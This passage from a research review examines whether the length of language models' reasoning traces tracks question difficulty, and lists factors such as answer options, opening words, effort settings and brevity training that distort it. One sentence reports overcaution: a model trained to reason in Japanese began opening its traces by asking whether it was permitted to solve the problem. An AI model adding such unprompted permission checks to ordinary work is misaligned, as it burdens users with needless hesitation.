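These correlations compare 30 averages, each taken over 40 questions, so they show little about how well a single trace would distinguish a harder question from an easier one. The number of repetitions also appears in the question, so a model could write more merely because that number is larger.

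The other consequence is that two unrelated questions asked together should take as many tokens as the same two asked separately. Across 250 pairs of competition problems, however, the token count for the pair differed from the sum of the separate counts by 32% to 53% on average, depending on the model. Each count comes from eight traces. If those varied as much as GPT-OSS-20B's, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15%, so most of the mismatch is probably real.

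In the most striking example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens on a question that only involved squaring than on a longer question that asked it to add first and then square. Its accuracy was also 12.5% lower on the squaring question. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, and with eight attempts per question, a 12.5% difference would be one more wrong answer.

Trace lengths don't add up across the parts of a question, so a researcher can't isolate the difficulty of the son's promise by subtracting the trace length for the household budget from the trace length for the whole problem.

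Zhang, Sun and colleagues improved the match by training models on correct examples whose lengths did add up. For the small distilled model, this training reduced the mismatch from 53% to 31% and raised the correlation with the number of steps from 0.875 to 0.977. How well trace length follows the number of steps therefore depends partly on the examples a model learned from.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

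Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Performative Thinking?* that the training examples explain most of the relationship between reasoning time and difficulty. Outsiders don't know what large models were trained on, so the researchers trained a small model from scratch, only on mazes.

The researchers solved each maze, a grid of 30 by 30 cells, with a standard search procedure called A\*. A\* gives each cell it reaches a score, which is the number of steps taken from the start plus an estimate of the steps left. The estimate counts the rows and columns to the goal and ignores walls. A cell that is 4 steps from the start and a combined 7 rows and columns from the goal scores 11. A\* explores from the cell with the lowest score first. The researchers recorded each cell that A\* added to its list and each cell it explored. The length of this record is an exact measure of how much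 work the maze takes A\*, and a maze with low-scoring dead ends produces a long record.

The researchers generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open cells. A model with about 380 million parameters learned to write the A\* search trace for each maze, followed by the route. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, it found a valid route 80% of the time, and its traces were visibly longer on mazes that required more work from A\*.

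The researchers then gave the model mazes from other generators. On one kind, borrowed from an earlier project, Searchformer, the relationship between the model's trace length and A\*'s work disappeared. On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid route in only 5, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues present these results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to tell how strong the relationship remained on mazes that were only slightly unfamiliar.

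They conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training examples, not on how much computation it needs. Their results don't fully support this. If length measured distance from the training data, it should change in a consistent direction as the mazes become less familiar, but on the Searchformer mazes, the lengths varied widely without following the difficulty. The results support the narrower claim that trace length follows difficulty only on problems similar to those in training.

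The empty grids are also weaker evidence than they seem. They look trivial to a person, but the model was trained only on mazes with a single route, and it failed on 95 of the 100 grids. When a search fails, its length may not show anything about the problem.

### Does this apply to large reasoning models?

Palod and colleagues' model learned by copying worked examples. Models like DeepSeek-R1 are also rewarded for correct answers, which lets them develop methods that nobody demonstrated. Palod and colleagues think this makes little difference, because the reward depends only on the answer and nothing pushes trace length to match difficulty. But such rewards can affect length indirectly. When Wu and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers, it shifted towards the number of steps that worked best.

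The best evidence on large models comes from tasks that researchers invented. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested models on a puzzle that works like a lighting circuit with several switches and one light. A record shows which switches were on in each of several trials and whether the light came on. Two of the switches control the light by a stated rule, and the model has to work out which two. The 3,000 puzzles had between 3 and 16 switches.

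The amount of text that DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model wrote grew linearly with the number of switches and trials. More switches and trials also make the prompt longer, so some of this growth could come from restating the record of trials. But the models also wrote more when the light required exactly one of the two switches that controlled it to be on than when it required both, and prompt length can't easily explain that difference. When both are required, a single trial with the light on rules out every pair that includes a switch that was off, whereas when exactly one is required, each trial rules out only about half the pairs, which leaves more to work through.

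Hu and colleagues interpret this as resource rationality, or using effort where the benefit justifies it. As the number of switches rose, the models more often stopped testing pairs one by one and started crossing out impossible pairs after each trial. This change of method is better evidence for their interpretation than the length of the text, because a model that mechanically followed one method would also write more on a bigger puzzle. It also shows that the number of steps required depends on the method. Going from 3 switches to 16 raises the number of possible pairs 40-fold, from 3 to 120, but the length of the text grew by less than that.

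*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) helps separate a question's size from the reasoning it requires. On tasks such as deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed its reasoning trace, and the trace's length rose linearly with the size of the problem. On other tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, it was nearly always right without reasoning, and its trace length stayed flat as the lists grew. If the model had simply written more about longer inputs, its traces would have grown on both kinds of task.

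Neither study measured how closely its puzzles resembled the training data, so the narrower version of Palod and colleagues' claim could still be true of large models. To test it, a researcher could give one model familiar and unfamiliar puzzles that take the same number of steps, and check whether trace length tracks the number of steps equally well on both. The answer would matter for moral questions, though Davidson's results with invented posts are somewhat reassuring.

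### Wasted reasoning on easy questions

Reasoning models often write far more than an easy question needs. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with models that answered directly, on simple tasks such as adding 7 and 2 or finding the date 1,000 days from now. The reasoning models took five to twenty times as long and did little or no better.

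We might expect so much waste to make trace length useless as a measure of difficulty, but on these questions it didn't. The table gives results for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on school mathematics and on questions about dates:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Words of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 1 | 97% | 100% | 256 |
| Mathematics, grade 3 | 89% | 97% | 350 |
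| Mathematics, grade 5 | 76% | 90% | 554 |
| Dates, level 1 | 96% | 99% | 162 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32% | 53% | 2,256 |
| Dates, level 5 | 9% | 45% | 3,079 |

The model answered grade 1 questions correctly 97% of the time without reasoning, so nearly all its reasoning on them was unnecessary. But it still wrote less than half as much on them as on the grade 5 questions. If a model wastes a similar proportion of its text on every question, all the traces get longer, but their order by length stays the same.

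The order of questions by trace length can change if the model wastes more reasoning on some than on others. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues split traces into parts that each ended in an answer, and found two common patterns. In Explorer, the model may find the right answer early but keeps trying alternatives. In Late Landing, it works towards one answer and reaches it near the end. An Explorer trace on an easy question could be as long as a Late Landing trace on a harder one. They therefore propose that overthinking begins when another step improves the expected answer by less than a chosen amount, regardless of the trace's length.

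*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* found that trace length followed difficulty better on easy questions than on hard ones. Two small models each made ten attempts at every question in a mathematics set. One of them, DeepScaleR, averaged 1,691 tokens on competition questions that both models always got right. It averaged 2,833 on questions that only it always got right, which were presumably harder. But its average fell from 6,646 tokens on questions that it sometimes solved and the other model never did to 5,846 on questions that neither ever solved. An 8,000-token cap held down both averages, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop still suggests that the model sometimes stopped early on the questions it was least able to answer.

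### When the puzzle is too hard

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) found a similar drop in much larger models. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a model distilled from R1.

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more and their accuracy declined. They began to write less near the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero. This drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Most of the traces were well below the maximum length, so the models had room to continue.

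The number of moves a puzzle takes did not predict well which puzzles the models would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. Like Palod and colleagues, they conclude that one can't tell how hard a problem is for a model without knowing what the model was trained on. They therefore compare trace lengths within each puzzle and not between puzzles.

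### The dispute over the drop

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the failures came from the design of the tests. A full Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the moves, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had counted attempts at River Crossing with six or more pairs as failures, although the puzzle has no solution at that size when the boat holds three people.

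Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had begun to collapse at seven or eight disks. The solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, and the models had up to 64,000. The first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255. Leaving out the end of a long list to save space wouldn't make the 40th move wrong, so the length of the answer can't be the main explanation.

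Lawsen's more useful objection is that a solution can be long without being hard to find. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas River Crossing requires searching for moves that don't break the rules. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. With a boat that holds four, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves, without using many tokens. It used the most tokens, and failed most often, with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where the rules allow few moves.

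This result supports using trace length as a measure of difficulty. The length of the model's traces indicated which puzzles it was likely to fail, whereas a count of moves would have ranked the puzzle with 100 pairs as the hardest.

The same researchers had Gemini solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. A run that ends at an early mistake uses few tokens in total, however hard the puzzle is, so they looked at the average number of tokens per request. This average rose with the number of disks up to about eight, then fell. But when two copies of the model took turns, they kept using many tokens on puzzles they couldn't solve, often moving the same disks back and forth. So a model may write less or more on a task it can't solve, depending on how researchers set up the test.

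### Do later models still write less on the hardest problems?

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, found no drop in average trace length. They gave four models 21 kinds of logic puzzle, including Sudoku-like grids, at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the average number of tokens, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Trivial | Easy for people | Normal for people | Hard for people |
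|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4,200 (84%) | 10,200 (70%) | 17,300 (58%) | 19,900 (6%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 10,300 (70%) | 19,000 (45%) | 23,100 (21%) | 23,600 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,700 (77%) | 20,600 (53%) | 27,000 (45%) | 36,800 (0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10,600 (77%) | 29,700 (56%) | 43,800 (41%) | 61,300 (1%) |

Between the last two levels, DeepSeek's traces grew by 36% and Kimi's by 40%, although both models almost stopped solving the puzzles. GPT-5's grew by 15% and Qwen's by 2%, so trace length barely separates the puzzles these two models sometimes solve from those they hardly ever solve. Traces could also have become shorter on some of the 21 kinds of puzzle without lowering the averages, if they became longer on others.

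Berdoz and colleagues also measured how directly a trace leads to its solution. They broke each trace into separate claims, such as "the cell in row 3, column 4 is 9", and worked out which claims supported which. Their measure is

efficiency = (log *V* − *H*) / (log *V* − log *S*)

where *V* is the number of claims in the trace, *S* is the smallest number of claims that states the solution, and *H* is the entropy of the argument, or how widely it spreads over the claims. Suppose a trace makes 200 claims and the solution takes 20 to state. If the argument spreads evenly over all 200, the efficiency is 0. If it is as concentrated as an even spread over 60 claims, the efficiency is about 0.52, and over 20 it is 1. Efficiency had no significant correlation with trace length, so a long trace isn't necessarily a disorganized one. Longer traces did contain proportionally more checking, so some of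 the extra length on hard puzzles may come from models checking their work more.

On difficult mathematics, however, models from 2026 still write less when the problems are hardest. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* sorted problems into four levels, and the models rarely solved any above the easiest. Its averages over all attempts, successful or not, were:

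| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34,900 | 51,200 | 40,900 | 26,900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26,800 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,300 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |

GPT-5.4 Pro's traces get longer and then shorter as the problems get harder, which is the pattern Shojaee and colleagues described. The other two models' traces only get shorter, perhaps because even the easiest level was near the limit of their ability. Each level has different problems rather than larger versions of one puzzle, so something other than difficulty could explain part of the change.

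Models have also improved, so they now collapse at larger problem sizes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. At medium and high effort, it was almost always right on chains of up to 1,024, but it made mistakes in a separate test with chains of 2,048. None of these studies repeated Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles with 2026 models. A current model might well solve the sizes that o3-mini failed on, and any drop in trace length would then begin at larger sizes.

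### Rising, flat and falling

Taken together, the tests suggest that the shape of the relationship depends on how well the model can do the task:

| How the model does | What happens to trace length as problems get harder | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without reasoning | Stays flat, or rises from a needlessly high starting point | Flat for GPT-5.2 on finding the largest number; rising for Qwen3-235B on school mathematics |
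| Often succeeds, with the help of reasoning | Rises | Nearly every large model tested, on logic puzzles, repeated calculations and the switch puzzle |
| Almost always fails | Continues to rise | DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 on logic puzzles |
| Almost always fails | Levels off | GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B on logic puzzles |
| Almost always fails | Falls | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and, less steeply, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Apple's puzzles; GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on mathematics |

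The models that kept rising and the models that fell were mostly tested on different problems, so the table doesn't show that DeepSeek V3.2 would behave differently from GPT-5.4 Pro on the same problems.

Once trace length starts to fall as problems get harder, an easy problem and a very hard one can have traces of the same length. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote less on the hardest mathematics than on the easiest, so a researcher who sorted those problems by trace length would rank the hardest level as the easiest. With puzzles, she would notice the mistake because accuracy on that level would be close to zero.

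There is no such warning in the case of the son's promise to his father. If a model writes a short trace about it, the model may have found the choice easy or stopped before considering much. The researcher could start with a version in which the right choice is plain, for example because the father has released his son from the promise, and then add one complication at a time. If the traces get longer at first and then shorter as the case gets more complicated, the short ones at the end probably don't mean the choice has become easy.

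## What changes trace length when the question stays the same

Adding complications to the son's dilemma one at a time is informative only if nothing else changes the length of the trace. But a reasoning model may write more because the question contains a number, because the prompt ends with a particular phrase, or because the trace happens to begin with "Okay". Some of these effects are as large as the differences researchers attribute to difficulty.

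### Answer options and numbers

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models write when answering questions that need almost no reasoning. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, wrote questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is, in 72 subjects. It then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept the question only if all eight answers matched the original answer, which left 1,327 questions.

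The researchers then added irrelevant options to the multiple-choice questions. Five Qwen3 models wrote about 42 more tokens on average for each extra option, so going from 4 to 12 options would add about 340 tokens. A model may have to mention each option to rule it out, even when the option is absurd and easy to reject.

Models also used substantially more tokens on questions with numerical answers than on multiple-choice or open-ended ones, although many of the numerical questions asked for simple facts. For four of the five Qwen3 models, reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy on these questions. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that heavy training on mathematics has taught models to treat any number as a sign that they need to calculate. In one example, a model correctly recalled early in its trace that Russia has 11 time zones, but then went back and forth between 9 and 11 and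 answered 9.

Models also wrote more about engineering and economics than about history, and Aggarwal and colleagues found no significant correlation between a subject's token count and the models' accuracy on it. This is weaker evidence that trace length is unrelated to difficulty, because the correlation was −0.46, so accuracy tended to be lower in the subjects where models wrote more. The study also selected only easy questions, so difficulty varied little.

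These effects make it risky to compare a factual question that involves numbers with a moral question written in prose. Suppose a model writes 900 tokens about Russia's time zones and 600 about a nurse who takes cash from a sleeping patient. The time zone question may be harder for the model, or its trace may be longer only because the answer is a number. If the factual question has four options and the moral one has two verdicts, the extra options could account for about 80 more tokens of the difference. Subtracting the effect of prompt length wouldn't help, because the time zone question is short.

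Two moral questions can differ in the same way. One version of the son's dilemma might say that care costs £1,400 a week and that he has £9,000 saved, while another says only that he can't afford it for long. If the first version gets a longer trace, some of the extra text may be useful work, such as calculating when the money will run out. A researcher could check by adding irrelevant numbers, such as the father's house number and birth year. If the trace gets just as long, the model is probably responding to the presence of numbers. *OptimalThinkingBench* contains only questions with clear answers, so it doesn't show how large this effect is on moral dilemmas.

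### The wording of the instructions

Aggarwal and colleagues also added short instructions to the end of each prompt. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their average trace on easy questions from 1,493 tokens to 1,147, or 23%. Adding "Let's think step by step" lengthened it by 10%. Accuracy on those questions changed by less than one percentage point with either instruction.

On difficult problems, the same instructions changed trace length by only −6% and +3%. Telling a model not to overthink therefore shortens all the traces and also makes easy questions look easier relative to hard ones. To avoid this, every item should come with the same instructions.

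### The first word of the trace

The first word a model writes can affect trace length much more than the instructions do. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On grade-school word problems, traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average than those that began with "To" or "First". The gap remained when the researchers made the models answer the same problems with each of the four openings, so problem difficulty does not fully explain it.

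Perhaps "Okay" leads to a chattier second sentence, which leads to a chattier third. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of existing traces, changed only the first one, and let the models continue:

| Model | Change to the first word | Average tokens still to come, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
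| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | "To" or "First" to "Okay" | 48 → 510 | 74.1% → 75.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | "To" or "First" to "Okay" | 43 → 75 | 82.8% → 83.0% |

The other 199 tokens were identical, so the effect can't depend entirely on the text that follows the opening. Liu and colleagues attributed part of it to a few positions in the trace. They compared the probabilities a model gave each next token after "First" and after "Okay", and found that a tenth of the positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. When they stopped the model from using the opening word at the most sensitive positions, the gap in trace length between the two openings shrank by 51% to 96%.

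Averaging several traces doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens after "Okay" and 500 after "First", whatever the question. If it opens with "Okay" 80% of the time on one question and 20% of the time on another, the averages will be 900 and 600, however many traces the researcher collects. If she runs the model herself, she can make every trace start with the same word. But if the model tends to choose "Okay" for hard questions, this would also remove some of the difference she wants to measure.

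### The language of the trace

The language of a question can also matter, as DeepSeek-R1's missing traces in Chinese show. Keeping the prompts in one language doesn't always control for this, because the trace may be in another. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, gave Qwen3-8B graduate-level science questions in Japanese, and only 34% of its traces contained any Japanese script that Chinese doesn't share.

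Jinnai also trained a model to reason in Japanese. During training, the model began to open its traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. This question appeared in nearly every trace on the science questions, but in only 31% of those on one set of programming problems. One sentence adds little to a long trace, but the difference shows that training can add text to traces on some subjects more often than on others, for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

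### Chance

The same question can produce traces of very different lengths, even when the prompt and settings are identical. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two attempts by GPT-OSS-120B at a contest problem about a rectangle inside a circle. One reached the right answer in 3,725 tokens, while the other took 27,724 and ended in a guess.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* tested three models on its story items and found that the variation in trace length between runs did not help to predict how long people took once the average length was known. The variation might have been useful if trace length varied more on harder questions.

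### The effort setting

Hu and Wang ran the two GPT-OSS models on six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlation with human response times, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and task, hardly changed with effort, staying between 0.51 and 0.52.

The results were a little over twice as likely if the setting doesn't change the correlation as if it does. A ratio of three is the usual threshold for moderate evidence, so this comparison was inconclusive. The nearly identical averages are more persuasive, since they make it unlikely that any effect is large enough to matter.

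The correlations may have stayed the same because the setting hardly changed the traces. The differences between settings were larger on logic and relational reasoning than on arithmetic, but still small next to the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much the model may write, and that training determines how much it writes on each question within that limit.

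A ceiling on trace length can shrink or erase the gap between two cases, whereas a setting that scales every trace preserves their ratio. Suppose a model writes 600 tokens about the nurse and 1,000 about the son. Doubling both would give 1,200 and 2,000, so the son's trace would still be 67% longer. A ceiling of 800 tokens would shorten only the son's trace, making it 33% longer than the nurse's. A ceiling of 500 would cut both to the same length, so the two cases would look equally hard.

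Hu and Wang's result supports comparing items at one fixed effort setting, because the match with human times would have been about as good at any of the three. *Reasoning about Reasoning* also supports this, because GPT-5.2's token counts rose linearly with problem size at every effort setting. Neither result justifies comparing one item at low effort with another at high effort.

Equal correlations also don't prove that the settings rank the items in the same order, because two sets of trace lengths can each have a correlation of 0.51 with human times while matching different parts of the variation in those times. Hu and Wang don't report how closely the trace lengths at one setting matched those at another.

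Their two models also come from one family, and other models respond differently. DeepSeek reports that its traces more than double in length as effort rises. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tested models for human-like cognitive biases, found that raising the reasoning limit increased Claude's token use but left GPT-5.1's unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had no effective limit. Researchers who change the setting should therefore check that the traces changed before drawing conclusions from it.

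Leaving the effort setting out of a request doesn't hold it fixed. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) sent requests without the setting to several models and found that they handled the omission differently, even when they came from the same company. Stating the setting every time is safer.

### When a developer releases a more concise model

Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers often train new versions to use fewer of them. If a new version wrote half as much on every item, the order of the items by trace length would stay the same, and so would the differences between their log lengths. But any fixed cut-off would stop working. A platform that sends decisions with traces over 1,000 tokens to a human reviewer would miss a hard case whose trace had shrunk from 1,400 to 700 tokens, and the reviewers might think the posts had become easier.

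Training shortens some traces proportionally more than others. Aggarwal and colleagues tested several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One method, L1, shortened traces by 12% on easy questions and 76% on hard ones, which removed most of the gap in length between them. Another, AdaptThink, shortened traces by 82% on easy questions and 13% on hard ones. Both methods add a length term to the reward, so knowing that a developer rewarded brevity isn't enough to predict how the scores will change.

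The subject matters too. Aggarwal and colleagues report token counts for the easy general questions and for the whole easy set, which also includes school mathematics. The overall figures appear to be simple averages of the two parts. If so, the lengths for mathematics must have been roughly as follows:

| Version of the model | Tokens on easy general questions | Tokens on easy mathematics (calculated) |
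|---|---|---|
| Original | 562 | 1,780 |
| VeriThinker (extra training on checking answers) | 430 | 950 |
| L1 | 562 | 1,510 |
| AdaptThink | 356 | 70 |

The original model wrote three times as much about mathematics as about general questions. After AdaptThink, it wrote five times as much about general questions as about mathematics. Judged by trace length, mathematics was the harder subject before the update and the easier one after it, although the questions were the same and accuracy on them had hardly changed. Developers usually train models to be brief on mathematics, so a similar update could make moral questions look harder relative to mathematics just because their traces shrank less.

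A method that removes a constant number of tokens would also distort the scores, by changing the ratios between them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". This saved about 1,000 tokens per response on mathematics problems of varying difficulty, with little loss of accuracy. If an easy problem's trace falls from 1,500 tokens to 500 and a hard one's from 3,000 to 2,000, their order stays the same, but the hard trace goes from twice as long as the easy one to four times as long.

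Trace length doesn't change predictably with model size either. In *When to Think and When to Look* (2025), larger models that answer questions about images wrote shorter responses at the same level of difficulty. But on Aggarwal and colleagues' easy general questions, the largest Qwen3 model wrote about 950 tokens and the smallest about 750.

A researcher can avoid these problems by recording the exact model version and rescoring every item when it changes. A platform can keep a set of cases that human reviewers have already found easy or hard, run them through each new version, and use the results to set a new cut-off. Both methods require knowing that the model has changed.

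### Counting deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues propose measuring effort by how the model computes each token instead of by how many tokens it writes. A language model computes each token in a series of layers (36 in GPT-OSS-120B), each of which revises the previous layer's result. A researcher can convert the intermediate result after any layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. These probabilities are often nearly final after a few layers for an easy token, such as the "and" in a familiar phrase, but they may keep changing until close to the last layer when the token is the result of a sum.

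To find where a prediction settles, Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities after each layer, *p*, with those after the last layer, *q*:

distance = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*)

where *H* is entropy. The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The prediction settles at the first layer where the distance is 0.5 or less. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the model, which for GPT-OSS-120B means layer 31 or later, the token is a deep-thinking token.

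Suppose the model is about to write "13". Up to layer 30, all the probability is on "12", so the distance is 1 (with entropy in bits). At layer 31, the probability is split evenly between "12" and "13", and the distance drops to about 0.31. The prediction settles at that layer, and "13" counts as a deep-thinking token. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the output.

Chen and colleagues compared this ratio with accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics questions and one of graduate-level science questions. They used models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, with 25 responses to each question. For each model and question set, they sorted the responses into fifths by the ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the five groups. The correlation averaged 0.69 over 32 combinations and was positive in 30 of them. The correlation between trace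 length and accuracy averaged −0.59.

With only five points, one of these correlations alone is weak evidence, but the pattern across 32 is hard to dismiss. However, the result can depend on the formula. When Chen and colleagues replaced the distance with another common measure of the difference between probabilities, one correlation changed from 0.87 to −0.70.

A high ratio predicts a right answer, but that doesn't make the ratio a measure of difficulty. If a hard question is one the model tends to get wrong, hard questions should have low ratios, even though a high ratio is supposed to indicate more thinking. Counting the deep-thinking tokens instead of taking their share doesn't help, because the count still depends mostly on length. In the two attempts at the rectangle problem, the short, correct attempt had a ratio of 19.0%, or about 710 deep-thinking tokens, and the long, wrong one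 had a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850.

The ratio shares some of the weaknesses of trace length. It fell when GPT-OSS-120B ran at higher effort, although accuracy rose, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may not be comparable across models or settings. In their example, the tokens that settled late were mostly answers and the results of calculations, while common words settled early. A moral argument in prose might therefore have a low ratio, even if the choice was hard, because it contains few numbers.

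Computing the ratio requires the results from every layer, so a researcher has to run the model herself. This rules out Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's commercial models. Hu and Wang suggest that this kind of measure may capture effort better than token counts, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with human response times or test it on moral questions. For now, most researchers have to keep using trace length and control for the other things that affect it.

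### Influences and controls

The table includes two influences from earlier comparisons, the length of the prompt and the choice of model:

| Influence | Effect on trace length | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant answer options | About 42 tokens longer per option | Give every item the same number of options |
| Numerical answers | Substantially longer | Compare only questions with the same kind of answer |
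| Instructions in the prompt | 23% shorter with "don't overthink", 10% longer with "think step by step" (easy questions) | Use the same instructions for every item |
| First word of the trace | Remaining text up to 71% shorter after changing "Okay" to "To" | Start every trace with the same word, if the model allows it |
| Language | Often no trace from DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, 500 to 700 tokens in English | Use one language, and check that the trace is in it |
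| Chance | 3,725 and 27,724 tokens on the same problem | Average several traces, which reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it |
| Higher effort setting | From no change to more than double | State the same setting in every request |
| Training for shorter traces | Shorter, by very different amounts for different subjects | Score all items with one version, and start again after an update |
| Longer prompt | Longer | Write items of equal length, or subtract the predicted effect |
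| Choice of model | Up to 80 times as many tokens on the same moral scenarios | Compare items within one model |
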